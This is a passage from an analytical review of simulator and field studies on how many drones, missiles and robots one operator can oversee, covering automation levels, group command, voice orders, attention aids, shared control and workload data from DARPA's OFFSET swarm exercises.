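Most operators do more than watch video. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (2003), Wickens, Dixon and Chang gave student pilots at the University of Illinois one or two simulated drones, each with its own display. (The methods section lists 36 pilots, but the abstract lists 24.) The pilots flew to ten assigned places and reported what they saw there, looked for other targets on the way, and watched gauges for faults. Whenever they found something, they had to circle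 it, zoom in and describe it.

The pilots worked under three conditions. In the basic one, they flew by hand and received all their information visually. In another, they heard their instructions and an alarm for each fault. In the last, an autopilot followed the route once they had entered the destination. Adding a second drone worsened performance on all three tasks, but the sounds and the autopilot each reduced the decline.

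Wickens and colleagues wanted to know whether people can work on two things at once or only switch between them. If attention is a single channel, a 20-second job and a 10-second job always take 30 seconds together. The fan-out equations add up interaction times in the same way. If attention is a limited supply that tasks share, a person may be able to do an easy job during a harder one, and the pair may take only 20 seconds. A refinement of this idea is that sight and hearing draw on separate supplies, so a person can take in an alarm while studying a picture.

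None of these theories explained all the results. The alarms let pilots notice faults while they were looking at something else, which would not be possible with a single channel. But in an earlier experiment with one drone, Wickens and Dixon found that alarms stopped helping when pilots were inspecting a target. The pilots could hear the sound but apparently kept their attention on the target. An operator who has zoomed in on one truck may likewise be slow to deal with even a loud alert from another drone.

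Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) concluded that one person could fully control two drones if the automation was reliable, but that even perfect automation could not stop performance from falling as workload rose. This summary of their conclusion comes from *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a comparison of capacity studies published in the *International C2 Journal*.

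Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, used more drones and more automation. Twenty-four US Air Force Academy cadets each supervised three drones and then five, or five and then three, in eight-minute trials. The drones flew themselves. The cadets had five tasks, in this order of priority: identify unknown aircraft, accept or reject new routes that the software proposed, pick out enemy tanks in still pictures, respond to a warning light, and count symbols on the map.

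| Measure | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Warning lights dealt with correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Time to judge a new route | 6.1 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Workload rating | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The cadets handled the tanks about as well with five drones as with three, but they made decisions more slowly and missed more lights. The tank pictures arrived in a queue, whereas a cadet had ten seconds to click on the light and copy a number once it turned yellow. The light therefore worked much like a veto window. The cadets knew the light was a low priority, and they would presumably have paid more attention to an alert about a strike. But with five drones they also took 40% longer to identify unknown aircraft, which was their top priority.

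### Approving and vetoing with four drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception for people supervising up to four simulated drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that management by consent produced the best performance scores and ratings for situation awareness and trust. Giving the software more freedom made performance worse. When the software was less reliable, people's trust in it declined as the number of drones grew, but their trust improved when they took an active part in planning and decisions.

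Cummings and Mitchell found the smallest loss of capacity under management by exception, but they were measuring delays, which are bound to shrink when software acts without waiting for approval. The number of decisions probably matters too. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that having to answer every proposal could overwhelm an operator with many drones. Requiring consent may therefore work best with four drones but be unworkable with forty.

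Operators may approve a target without thinking about it, even when their approval is required. In tests with combat drones that proposed their own targets for approval, R. D. Dunlap found that operators grew used to accepting the proposals, which were usually correct, and killed more non-targets at higher levels of automation. Dunlap's team had tried four, six and eight drones per operator, and settled on four.

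### Assigning missiles and munitions to targets

In the experiments with the most aircraft, participants did a different kind of work. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, but participants had to redirect one when an urgent target came up, while also doing other tasks of varying difficulty.

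With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures and had poorer situation awareness, so Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put the limit at 12 missiles. The results also supported limiting operators' busy time to 70%. But these operators were matching missiles to targets and had no video to search, so the experiment does not show that anyone can identify targets for 12 drones.

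The Air Force series included a similar experiment with simulated search munitions, which look for a target and then fly into it. Twelve men directed 4, 8 or 16 munitions. They decided which targets to attack by studying still images from a laser scanner. The images showed each possible target from the top, side, front and back. In manual control, the men authorised each attack separately. In the other mode, software coordinated the attacks so that all the munitions would strike at about the same time.

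Nearly every munition hit a target, even with 16 of them. As the number of munitions grew, average planning time rose from 39 to 105 seconds in manual control and from 22 to 70 seconds with the software. Workload also rose, and confidence tended to fall. But planning time per munition fell from almost 10 seconds to less than 7 in manual control and from 5.6 to 4.4 with the software. The participants may have become more efficient, or they may have looked less carefully at each target. The number of hits does not distinguish between these explanations, because a hasty decision can still be right when the targets are easy to recognise.

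### Keeping track of the drones

Before judging an alert, the operator has to know which drone sent it and where that drone is. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) tested this with five professional military helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,265 flight hours. In an attack-helicopter simulator, they used a touch-screen map to send automated drones to fly, investigate or attack. They began with one drone and worked up to seven. Every so often, a message told them to look at a particular drone, and cameras recorded how long their eyes took to find it.

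The median response time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. Response times also varied more with six or seven drones than with three or four. Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots became less aware of the drones' positions when there were more than two, although they had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the pilots were almost as quick with four drones as with two. The number of drones also only increased during the experiment, so its effect can't be separated from those of practice and fatigue.

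Recordings of where the pilots looked show that when they knew where a drone was, their eyes went almost straight to it. When they were less sure, they often looked first at a different drone, commonly one they had just been dealing with. On the map, this mistake delayed the pilots by a fraction of a second. An operator under pressure who made the same mistake with armed drones and didn't notice could send an attack order to the wrong one.

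The number of drones can also change during a mission. Hunt and colleagues studied this in two experiments. In one, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips. In the other, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of 4 to 16. Workload was elevated after a small decrease, most clearly when two drones left and less clearly when four did.

After small increases, by contrast, people tended to report the same or less workload than they did for a swarm of that size when the previous clip had shown the same number of drones. Large decreases slightly improved accuracy, and large increases lowered it. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful, and one reported feeling "panicked". Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones a few at a time. They also point out that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators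 would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

### Why published limits range from one drone to more than a dozen

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed several simulator studies and recorded the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively in each. Besides the work described above, they included a study of search munitions by Lewis and colleagues, one of air traffic control by Hilburn and colleagues, and their own group's experiments on attacks against air defences. They also estimated how much the software did in each study.

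| Study | Vehicles | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, no aids | Drones | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| Dixon and colleagues, autopilot | Drones | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Dixon and colleagues, sound alerts | Drones | Manual | Consent | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | Drones | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Dunlap | Combat drones | Consent | Consent | 4 |
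| Cummings and colleagues | Combat drones | Consent | Choice of options, or consent | 5 |
| Lewis and colleagues | Search munitions | Automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Hilburn and colleagues | Aircraft under air traffic control | Exception | None | 11 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Cruise missiles | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

Automation explains part of the spread. In every study, software kept the aircraft stable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues find that capacity levels off at four or five vehicles under management by consent, and reaches 8 to 12 only when the software has more autonomy in navigation or in mission decisions. The missile study suggests that autonomy in navigation may be enough, because its operators had the highest capacity in the table even though they still approved the mission decisions. If that holds for armed drones, designers could assign more drones to each operator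 without giving up approval of each strike, at least until the approvals take up all the operator's time.

The comparison cannot prove this, because the tasks changed along with the automation. A cruise missile flies fast and in one direction, with little time or fuel for anything except a change of target. A reconnaissance drone can circle, zoom in and look again, all of which takes the operator's time. Lewis and colleagues' figure of eight also assumes that the munitions can detect targets and divide the work without human help, which no operational munition could do at the time. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies with other aims.

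The studies also had no common standard for acceptable performance, because in most of them experts watched the operators and judged whether they were doing well enough. The choice of standard can considerably change how many drones or videos an operator is said to be able to handle. In the simulated streets, requiring operators to find at least 95% of the targets would limit them to two videos, while requiring 90% would allow four. Nelson and colleagues' cadets could manage five drones if judged only on the tanks, but only three if they also had to deal with 90% of the warning lights.

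Another way to set the standard is to assign a cost to mistakes. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a computer model that added up the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays when one operator directed several combat drones. The best number was two to four drones, and performance was clearly worse beyond about five. As in Crandall and Cummings's maze, the best number depends on the cost assigned to each kind of failure. The model did not include the cost of a wrong strike.

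Some published limits are only the largest number the researchers tested. Ruff and colleagues tested no more than four drones, so they could not have found a limit of six. In the Air Force experiment with search munitions, people still hit nearly all their targets with 16, the highest number tested. Judged by hits alone, this would be the highest limit of all, but it would apply to choosing targets from still images, not to watching 16 videos.

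### Students in simulators and soldiers under fire

Laboratory experiments are well suited to isolating the effect of a single change. If the same people miss more targets when watching four videos than when watching one, the extra videos are probably the cause, as long as the order varies and the footage is comparable. Soldiers have the same limits on vision and attention as cadets, so they should also find it harder to search four videos than one.

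The exact numbers are much less likely to carry over, and they could be too low or too high. Months of training might let a soldier handle more drones than a cadet who has just learned the system. But the cadets worked in a quiet room, and none of their drones broke down. Nelson and colleagues suspect that a fire or a missile hit on one aircraft could reduce the sensible number per operator to two or three. The experiments with Navy personnel and helicopter pilots have the same problem, because those participants were also safe indoors.

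The tests were also short. The videos lasted one to five minutes and the cadets' trials lasted eight, whereas Wickens and colleagues note that people watching for rare targets commonly become less alert within the first half hour. Targets in the simulated streets were frequent, with ten in every five minutes of video. A real operator might watch for hours before one appears, and the long wait alone could cause them to miss it. The simulated pictures were also unusually clear, because Carretta and colleagues left out radio interference and glare to keep conditions the same for everyone.

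In most of these experiments, identifying a target meant matching an object to a description, such as an SUV with its tailgate open. Participants didn't have to decide whether the people near it were fighters or civilians, or whether a strike would be lawful. Mistakes harmed nobody, and the student pilots earned $8 an hour with a chance to win a $10 prize. A soldier afraid of killing a civilian might mark fewer objects than the students did, and one under attack might mark more.

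## Ways to raise the number, and what each costs in oversight

In the laboratory studies, operators handled the most vehicles when software did most of the flying. To raise the number further, designers can let the operator command drones in groups or give orders in ordinary language, add software that steers the operator's attention, or share the drones among several operators. All of these save the operator work, but some of that work is how the operator keeps track of what the drones are doing.

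### Commanding groups by plays

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes two styles of managing robots. In the sequencing style, a person instructs one robot, leaves it alone and moves on to the next. The basic fan-out equation assumes this style. In the playbook style, the person divides the robots into groups, picks a play for each group and steps in when something fails. OFFSET's tactics are plays of this kind.

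Calling plays for groups of drones, instead of instructing each drone, saves more time as the number of drones grows. In an example with invented figures, each drone needs one new instruction every ten minutes, which takes the operator 10 seconds to give. If the operator instead divides the drones into four groups, calling a play takes 20 seconds per group. In the same ten minutes, one drone in ten gets stuck and needs 20 seconds of individual help, and each drone sends one alert that takes 20 seconds to judge.

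| Operator's work in every 600 seconds | 40 drones | 80 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing drones one by one | 400 seconds | 800 seconds |
| Calling plays for four groups | 80 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Helping stuck drones | 80 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Judging alerts | 800 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

Instructing drones one by one takes twice as long when there are twice as many, but commanding them as a group with plays takes no longer. If the operator also had to keep the drones out of each other's way by hand, the effort could grow even faster than the number of drones, because 40 drones form 780 pairs. But plays don't reduce the alerts, which already take more time than the operator has at 40 drones. Group command therefore helps much less if a person has to approve every strike.

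*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), a study by NASA, US Air Force and Israeli researchers, tested plays with six pairs of young men who regularly played video games. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones. One man watched a building in a town centre while the other watched a suburban road. They marked civilian vehicles, tracked military ones and attacked any military vehicle on which a gun appeared.

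Fern and colleagues compared the plays with manual control and with a set of camera tools, one of which pointed several cameras at the same spot. One play kept watch on a building and another patrolled a road. A third locked the cameras onto a target and readied a laser and a missile, but the participant still had to switch on the laser and fire the missile.

| Measure | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
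|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles correctly attacked | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack one in the town | 64.5 seconds | 32.2 seconds | 33.1 seconds |
| Civilian vehicles correctly marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat questions answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

The plays had the highest overall score, but their lead over manual control was not statistically significant. Their clearest advantage was in the town, where they cut the time for an attack by about half. That also left participants half a minute less to notice a mistake. The accuracy figures don't show whether this mattered, because they count only the armed vehicles that participants attacked, not any other vehicles they hit by mistake.

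Participants were poor judges of which aids helped them. They rated the camera tools and the plays equally useful, at 6.75 out of 7, even though they attacked far fewer of the armed vehicles when they had the camera tools.

A play also doesn't specify what the robots should do when it ends. Goodrich and colleagues had 11 people direct three robots that had to catch three others, and each catch required two pursuers. One command moved the whole team to a chosen place. In one version, the robots then stopped and waited for orders, while in another, each robot chose its own next behaviour, such as wandering or following an opponent. The robots stayed in contact with their opponents more of the time when they chose for themselves. Designers of armed swarms may want to do the same, but the drones would then do things that the operator had not ordered.

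Operators may switch to group control even if nobody designs for it. The designers of the earlier maze experiment expected people to attend to one robot after another, but overloaded people stationed robots in different areas and ignored those with nothing nearby. Goodrich and colleagues reinterpret this as a simple form of the playbook style and compare it to a "zone defense" in sport. A rule that the operator must supervise each drone individually could fail in the same way once there are too many drones.

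Perkins's dissertation finds that large teams need group commands. Its extended fan-out model counts the operator's poorer view of each robot and weaker control over it as measurable drawbacks of the larger team. In an armed swarm, for instance, a display might show that a search is 80% complete without showing that one drone has strayed over a school. Even an operator who noticed might have no way to recall that drone without stopping the whole search. After a new order, the operator may also have to wait for the swarm to settle before its behaviour makes sense.

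### Orders in ordinary language

An operator who calls a play still has to choose it from a menu and fill in the details. The Pentagon's orchestrator competition aims to replace the menus. In DIU's announcement, Donovan asks for software that lets people give commands in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". It must also accept touch commands and work with any make of vehicle. Defense One (2026) describes the competition as a shift from buying drones in bulk to the harder problem of commanding different makers' drones as a group.

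The competition is a series of increasingly difficult sprints. A company that fails one is eliminated, while the best performers can move straight to contracts for fielding their software. SpaceX and xAI entered, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

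TechRadar described the competition as lasting six months. It was still unfinished in November, ten months after its launch, when the Department of War said it would publish the results when the competition ended, Newsroom America reports.

In such a system, a language model turns the operator's words into a structured instruction that specifies which drones should act, where, and under what restrictions. Planning software then works out the routes. If the operator says, "Hold the road north of the bridge and stop any armour that tries to cross," the model has to determine which bridge is meant, what counts as armour, and whether "stop" means report, block or attack. The operator would have to make these choices explicitly in a menu, but may not notice them when the model makes them.

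The software could read the order back before acting, but this takes time, and repeating the operator's own words would not resolve the ambiguity. A map of the chosen road, with a list of the objects the drones may attack, would better show how the software interpreted the order, but the operator would still have to check both carefully.

OpenAI is working with two of the competing companies. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in weapons integration or targeting authority. That is a real restriction, but translation can still affect who gets attacked. For example, if the model turns "armour" into a list of labels that includes armoured ambulances, it has widened the set of targets.

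Group command makes each misunderstanding more serious. Suppose an operator gives 30 orders an hour and the software misreads one in a hundred, or about one every three hours. If each order goes to ten drones, a single error can send all ten to the wrong place.

Giving commands by voice instead of clicking may not let an operator supervise many more drones, because Olsen and Wood attributed little of the interaction time to entering commands. Software that also chose the drones and worked out the plan would save more time. But an operator who hasn't made the plan will find it harder to keep the clear understanding of the system that Donovan wants.

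### Software that directs the operator's attention

The simplest way to direct an operator's attention is an alarm. Goodrich and colleagues had 16 people guide a robot through a maze while doing sums. People took longer to notice that the robot had stopped when it could follow a series of waypoints by itself than when they steered it. Adding a beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. With forty drones, though, several alarms may sound at once, and software then has to help the operator decide which to answer first.

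Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, tried to calculate the best order in which to attend to the robots. They reused Crandall and Cummings's 2007 task, a search for objects in a maze. In an initial experiment with 16 people, scores again peaked at four to six robots. People with eight robots could have matched the score for six by leaving two idle, but only three people used fewer than eight. Operators with too many armed drones may likewise try to use them all.

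The researchers modelled the team in four parts: how a robot's state changes while the operator attends to it, how it changes while the operator neglects it, how long the operator takes to choose the next robot, and which robot the operator chooses. They took the first three from recorded behaviour and looked for the best rule for the fourth. The rule ranked the robots' needs, such as a new goal or a new route, for each of the eight minutes. With 24 possible rankings in each minute, there were about 110 billion possible rules, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The model predicted that the resulting rule would raise the average score by nearly three points.

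Twelve new people then tried three versions of the display, each with eight robots. In one, they chose the robots themselves. In another, the display highlighted recommended robots, but they could ignore the advice. In the third, they clicked "Next" and the software chose for them.

The scores did not differ significantly. People reported the lowest workload when the software chose the next robot, but they took about 1.6 seconds longer over each robot than when they chose for themselves. Crandall and colleagues attribute this partly to the time people needed to understand the situation of a robot they had not picked. The same problem could be worse for someone sent straight to an alert about a possible target. They would have to work out what the drone had been doing and what was nearby, and might approve a strike without finding out.

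With highlighting, people's choices matched the advice about 60% of the time, compared with 50% when they could not see it. Eight of the 12 people liked the highlighting version best, and several said it had drawn their attention to robots they might have missed. Eight liked the fully automatic version least. Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide the operator's attention but not dictate it.

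The researchers also found that a small change in equipment could make such a model's predictions wrong. After a computer upgrade, the mouse's scroll wheel was more sensitive, and the average time for the map search that stood in for examining images fell from 20 seconds to 15. The model's predictions were off until the researchers entered the new times. In combat, bad weather or an unfamiliar kind of target could presumably have the same effect.

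Advice can also make performance worse, as it did for the people who became fixated on the schedule in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four drones. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), a fuller account of that experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan say the likely cause was the shading that marked busy periods on the timeline, because it drew attention too far ahead. People with this display kept asking for later deadlines, even when it was too late to have much chance of getting one, and had the worst scores in the harder sessions.

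The same experiment recorded wrong strikes, in which participants destroyed a target after an order, shown in red and accompanied by a sound, to remove it from the plan. This happened eight times, seven of them in the harder sessions. In their summary, Mitchell and colleagues single out management by exception as having more of these errors, but their own test found no significant difference between the four displays. There is stronger evidence that busier operators made more wrong strikes.

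*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) reported better results with simpler decisions. Thirty volunteers in South Korea supervised six simulated drones that flew themselves. When a drone entered a mission zone, the volunteer had until the drone left to look for a target in a photograph and click a button to report or fire on it, or another button if there was none. There were 170 such tasks in ten minutes.

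The adaptive version of the control station added countdowns and colours that showed which drones were running out of time. It also tracked the volunteer's gaze and recommended which drone to deal with next, based partly on how long that person usually took. If someone needs three seconds for a task, for example, there is no point in starting one with two seconds left when another has four.

| Measure | Ordinary station | Adaptive station |
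|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.20 seconds | 2.93 seconds |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Fan-out | 3.01 | 3.26 |

The improvements are small but statistically significant. According to the results section, volunteers used the two stations in random order, but the procedure description puts the ordinary station first. If that order was fixed, practice could explain some of the gain. The gap between completed and successful tasks is about 7% with either station, or roughly 12 tasks per person. If these were wrong answers, the adaptive station helped people answer more tasks in time but did not make their answers more accurate. Volunteers also found the recommendation less helpful than the colours on the drone panels.

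Lim and colleagues' station changed what the operator saw but not the drones' autonomy. Other designs could give the drones more autonomy when the operator's workload rises. Lim and colleagues describe a prototype from the US Naval Postgraduate School that combines a heart-rate and posture monitor with three modes of assigning missions. In manual mode, the operator assigns every mission. In interactive mode, software assigns the missions and the operator can rearrange them. In full automation, the operator can only watch.

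An armed drone system that moved towards full automation under stress would take control from the operator when the situation was most confusing. It could also change modes for the wrong reason. Goodrich and colleagues compare unwarranted changes in autonomy to false alarms, which can make people stop relying on warnings. An operator who is unsure of the current mode may also wait for an approval request that never comes, because the software no longer needs approval.

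### Sharing the drones among several operators

Two people sharing a swarm can supervise more drones than either could alone, even though adding people seems to defeat the purpose of having one operator for many drones. They can also divide the work in ways that one person cannot.

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search simulated buildings for explosives, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six bomb-detecting robots, and others had those six plus eight minesweepers, which needed less attention. The researchers measured people's spare attention by having a simulated commander ask them questions in a chat window every 12 or 13 seconds.

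People in pairs each controlled over 35% fewer robots than people working alone. Pairs with both kinds of robot also answered 42% more of the commander's questions and reported 27% less time pressure. But pairs did not find many more explosives. In 20 minutes, a pair found an average of 30.5 mines, compared with 28 for a person working alone. Most of the mines were near the entrances to buildings, and once these were gone the rest were harder to find. With only the six bomb-sniffers, a pair found an average of about seven bombs and a person alone found five. After the researchers divided each pair's total by two, the difference could have been due to chance.

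The pairs tended to find more mines when one person concentrated on the minesweepers. Whetten and colleagues measured this specialisation by how unevenly the partners divided these robots, and it correlated with the number of mines found at 0.89. Two people supervising an armed swarm could divide the work similarly, with one directing the drones and the other judging the targets. The person judging targets would then not have to stop examining a truck to rescue a stuck drone.

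Whetten and colleagues then used a simulation to ask how much spare capacity an operator should have. They define it as

spare capacity = 1 − (robots in use / fan-out)

so an operator with a fan-out of ten who uses five robots has 50% to spare. In the simulation, an operator with ten robots gets back to each one only as it reaches the minimum acceptable performance. An operator with five can return sooner and keep all of them well above the minimum.

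Total performance was highest when operators had 50% spare capacity, so five robots with enough attention did better than ten with too little. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication. The simulated operators made no errors and lost no time switching between robots, and Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions. But the general benefit of spare capacity fits the studies in which performance fell once people were busy more than 70% of the time.

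Fern and colleagues tested a way for two people to share control of drones. Both partners could see every camera, but only one at a time could control a given drone. To take over a drone, a participant pressed a button and waited for the partner to approve. The pairs scored 62% with five drones and 55% with three, so they could make use of the extra aircraft. But five drones is only two and a half per person, and the experiment does not show how much sharing helped, because nobody worked alone. The partners were also friends or co-workers, who may cooperate better than strangers.

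Fern and colleagues note that operators who share drones also need to keep track of who is responsible for each aircraft, target and mission. Someone who takes over a drone shortly before a strike may not know what its camera has already shown, and each partner may assume that the other has checked the target. Two operators could also check each other's decisions, but only if the procedure requires it. In this experiment, participants had to confirm an armed vehicle with a second drone's camera before firing, but the same person could use both cameras, so the rule did not require a second person to check the target.

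In the invented example with 40 drones, judging the alerts took 800 seconds of work every 600 seconds, more than one person can do. Two people who did nothing else would each be busy for 400 seconds, or 67% of the time. A third person would have to direct the swarm, which brings the ratio down to about 13 drones per person. If a second person also had to confirm every alert, the judging work would double and the team would need five people, or one for every eight drones.

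## What the DARPA OFFSET exercises measured

Between 2018 and 2021, OFFSET tested swarms of real vehicles outdoors, where batteries ran down, radios failed and drones got in each other's way. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020) describes the aim as giving small ground units swarms of up to 250 vehicles for use in cities. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each built a complete swarm with its own control system. Only Raytheon's team, which included Adams, published measurements of its operators' workload.

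### Six exercises, mostly in mock towns

The first exercise took place indoors in March 2018, at a New York fire department training site. The other five were at military training grounds in California, Georgia, Mississippi, Washington state and Tennessee. DARPA numbered the exercises from zero and cancelled one because of COVID-19, so the sixth and last, in November 2021, is called FX-6.

Raytheon's swarm grew from at most 55 drones and 30 ground robots in December 2019 to 139 drones and 44 ground robots at FX-6. The team had planned to bring at least 250 vehicles, according to Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. All 183 were small commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each, and the drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before someone had to change the battery.

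In the FX-6 scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised disease in a town. The swarm had to scout the town, isolate the main targets, raid buildings and seize key ground. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the Northrop Grumman team's paper, describes a site about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. The organisers put up 1,901 different printed tags, some of them representing building labels or pieces of intelligence.

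Bluetooth signals stood in for weapons. A tag representing a bomb could disable a vehicle that came within range, and a vehicle with the right simulated payload could disable the bomb. Disabled drones flew back to the launch area, where a person walked among them and reactivated them with a Bluetooth device.

### The virtual-reality interface

*Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the virtual reality interface that Raytheon's operators used. The operator wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, like a military sand table. One hand controller moved, turned and resized the model, and the other selected things in it. Pointing at a vehicle brought up a symbol with its battery level, radio connection and current tactic. At FX-6 the operator stood in a second-floor room of a concrete-block building and could hear the drones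 take off but not see them.

The display hid some things by default to stay readable. Hostile fighters and other hazards appeared at any viewing distance, but non-combatants appeared only when the operator moved in very close. The default is sensible for scouting, and the operator could choose to show everything. But an operator about to order an attack could see the hostile icon from across the town and miss the civilian next to it.

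Most of the early activity in a shift came from a mission plan that the team had written beforehand and tested in simulation. The plan was a tree of tactics, and the operator started each branch by pressing a virtual red button. Each button usually sent vehicles to a different part of the town, which reduced the risk of collisions.

Brown and Adams describe the most common tactic, surveying a building. It needs four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Software called the dispatcher picks the nearest suitable drones. Each one climbs to a random height, which at FX-6 was between 25 and 50 metres, and plans its own path to the building. It descends there to read any tags, sometimes to within a few metres of the ground, then flies back to where it took off. An operator could order this with two clicks, one to choose the building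 and one to send the request.

One of the operators told Adams and colleagues that the interface had no real way to change the plan in response to new threats, so the operators issued extra tactics. Starting the plan took little effort but caused a lot of anxiety, because pressing the wrong button could have serious consequences.

Walker and colleagues also report that, as a shift went on, operators often switched from commanding groups to directing vehicles one at a time as the automation and radio links failed. Some tasks required individual control anyway, such as positioning a robot precisely to disable a bomb in a doorway.

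Operators issued an average of 147 tactics per shift at FX-6, up from 33 at the previous exercise. Walker and colleagues take this as support for their view that interface improvements let operators put vehicles to work faster. That is plausible, but tactics also include commands to stop a vehicle, bring it home or free it when it is stuck, so the higher count may partly reflect more problems.

### Counting the vehicles

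Published accounts of FX-6 differ widely on how many vehicles one operator supervised. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reports 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. Walker and colleagues give a maximum of 226, and Northrop Grumman's team gives 174 for its own swarm. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives up to 250 at once over the whole project. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives more than 300, but that figure combines both teams.

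Part of the difference comes from what people counted. A vehicle counts as staged once the team has set it out in the launch area, and as deployed if it leaves that area at least once during the shift. It is active only while it is carrying out a task. Simulated vehicles appeared on the same map as the real ones and took the same commands.

On 16 November, for example, Raytheon's team staged 91 real vehicles. The operator deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the operator deployed 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of which must have been simulated. Fewer would have been active at any moment, because drones kept landing for new batteries and hazards disabled many vehicles soon after they set out.

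The maximum of 226 vehicles under the operator's control includes idle ones. It must also include simulated vehicles, because the team owned only 183 real ones. Walker and colleagues add that some apparently idle vehicles could not have taken an order, because they had failed without the operator's knowledge.

Simulated vehicles were also easier to supervise in one respect, because they never blocked each other. Adding 30 of them tested whether the operator could command a larger swarm, but not whether the operator could handle 30 more machines that might get stuck or crash.

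### How often the operators were overloaded

Adams and colleagues collected workload data on 12 of the Raytheon team's 20 shifts at FX-6. Two people took turns as operator, and both had helped develop the system since 2017. A workload estimate of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides the overload estimates by the 11,804 normal ones instead of the total.) At one estimate every five seconds, that is about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. No estimates were in the underload range.

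The table gives the results for each shift. The vehicle counts come mainly from the briefings before each shift, so they show how many vehicles the team planned to have available, not how many flew.

| Shift | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Overload estimates | Share of usable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 72 | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0% |
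| 11 Nov, 18:00 | 0 | 17, then 93 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 Nov, 08:30 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 25 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov, 08:00 | 93 | up to 118 | 12 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 127 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | 118 planned, later 81 | up to 125 | 76 | 6.1% |
| 17 Nov, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 25 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 (two operators, one measured) | 140 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

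The shifts on 11 November took place in a hotel conference room because it was raining, so a third of the shifts with data involved no real vehicles. In the other eight, the operators were overloaded in 2.9% of the estimates. Leaving out the hotel shifts therefore hardly changes the overall result.

The paper's title refers to 100 robots, but in the shifts with workload data, no single operator ran a mission with 100 real vehicles. The closest was on 14 November, with 93 by the paper's count, although its separate figures for ground robots and drones add up to only 86. The 118 planned for 17 November never flew as a group. Single operators passed 100 only when simulated vehicles were included.

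Overload also had little to do with the number of vehicles. The highest share of overload came from a shift in the hotel with 26 simulated vehicles, and one of the lowest came from the shift with about 90 real ones. One would hope for this result from group command, but it also means that something other than swarm size was overloading the operators.

### What caused the peaks

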